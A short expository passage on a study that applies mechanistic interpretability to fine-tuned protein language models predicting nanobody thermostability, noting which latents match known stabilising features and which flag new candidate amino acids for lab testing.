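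The strongest candidates for new knowledge are more specific than a new concept. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes latents associated with heat resistance in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some marked features that biologists already knew to be stabilising, such as certain chemical bonds, while others marked amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. Experts had to work out by hand what each latent might mean, and the newly marked amino acids are still candidates. A laboratory could test them by replacing each one and measuring the temperature at which the nanobody unfolds.
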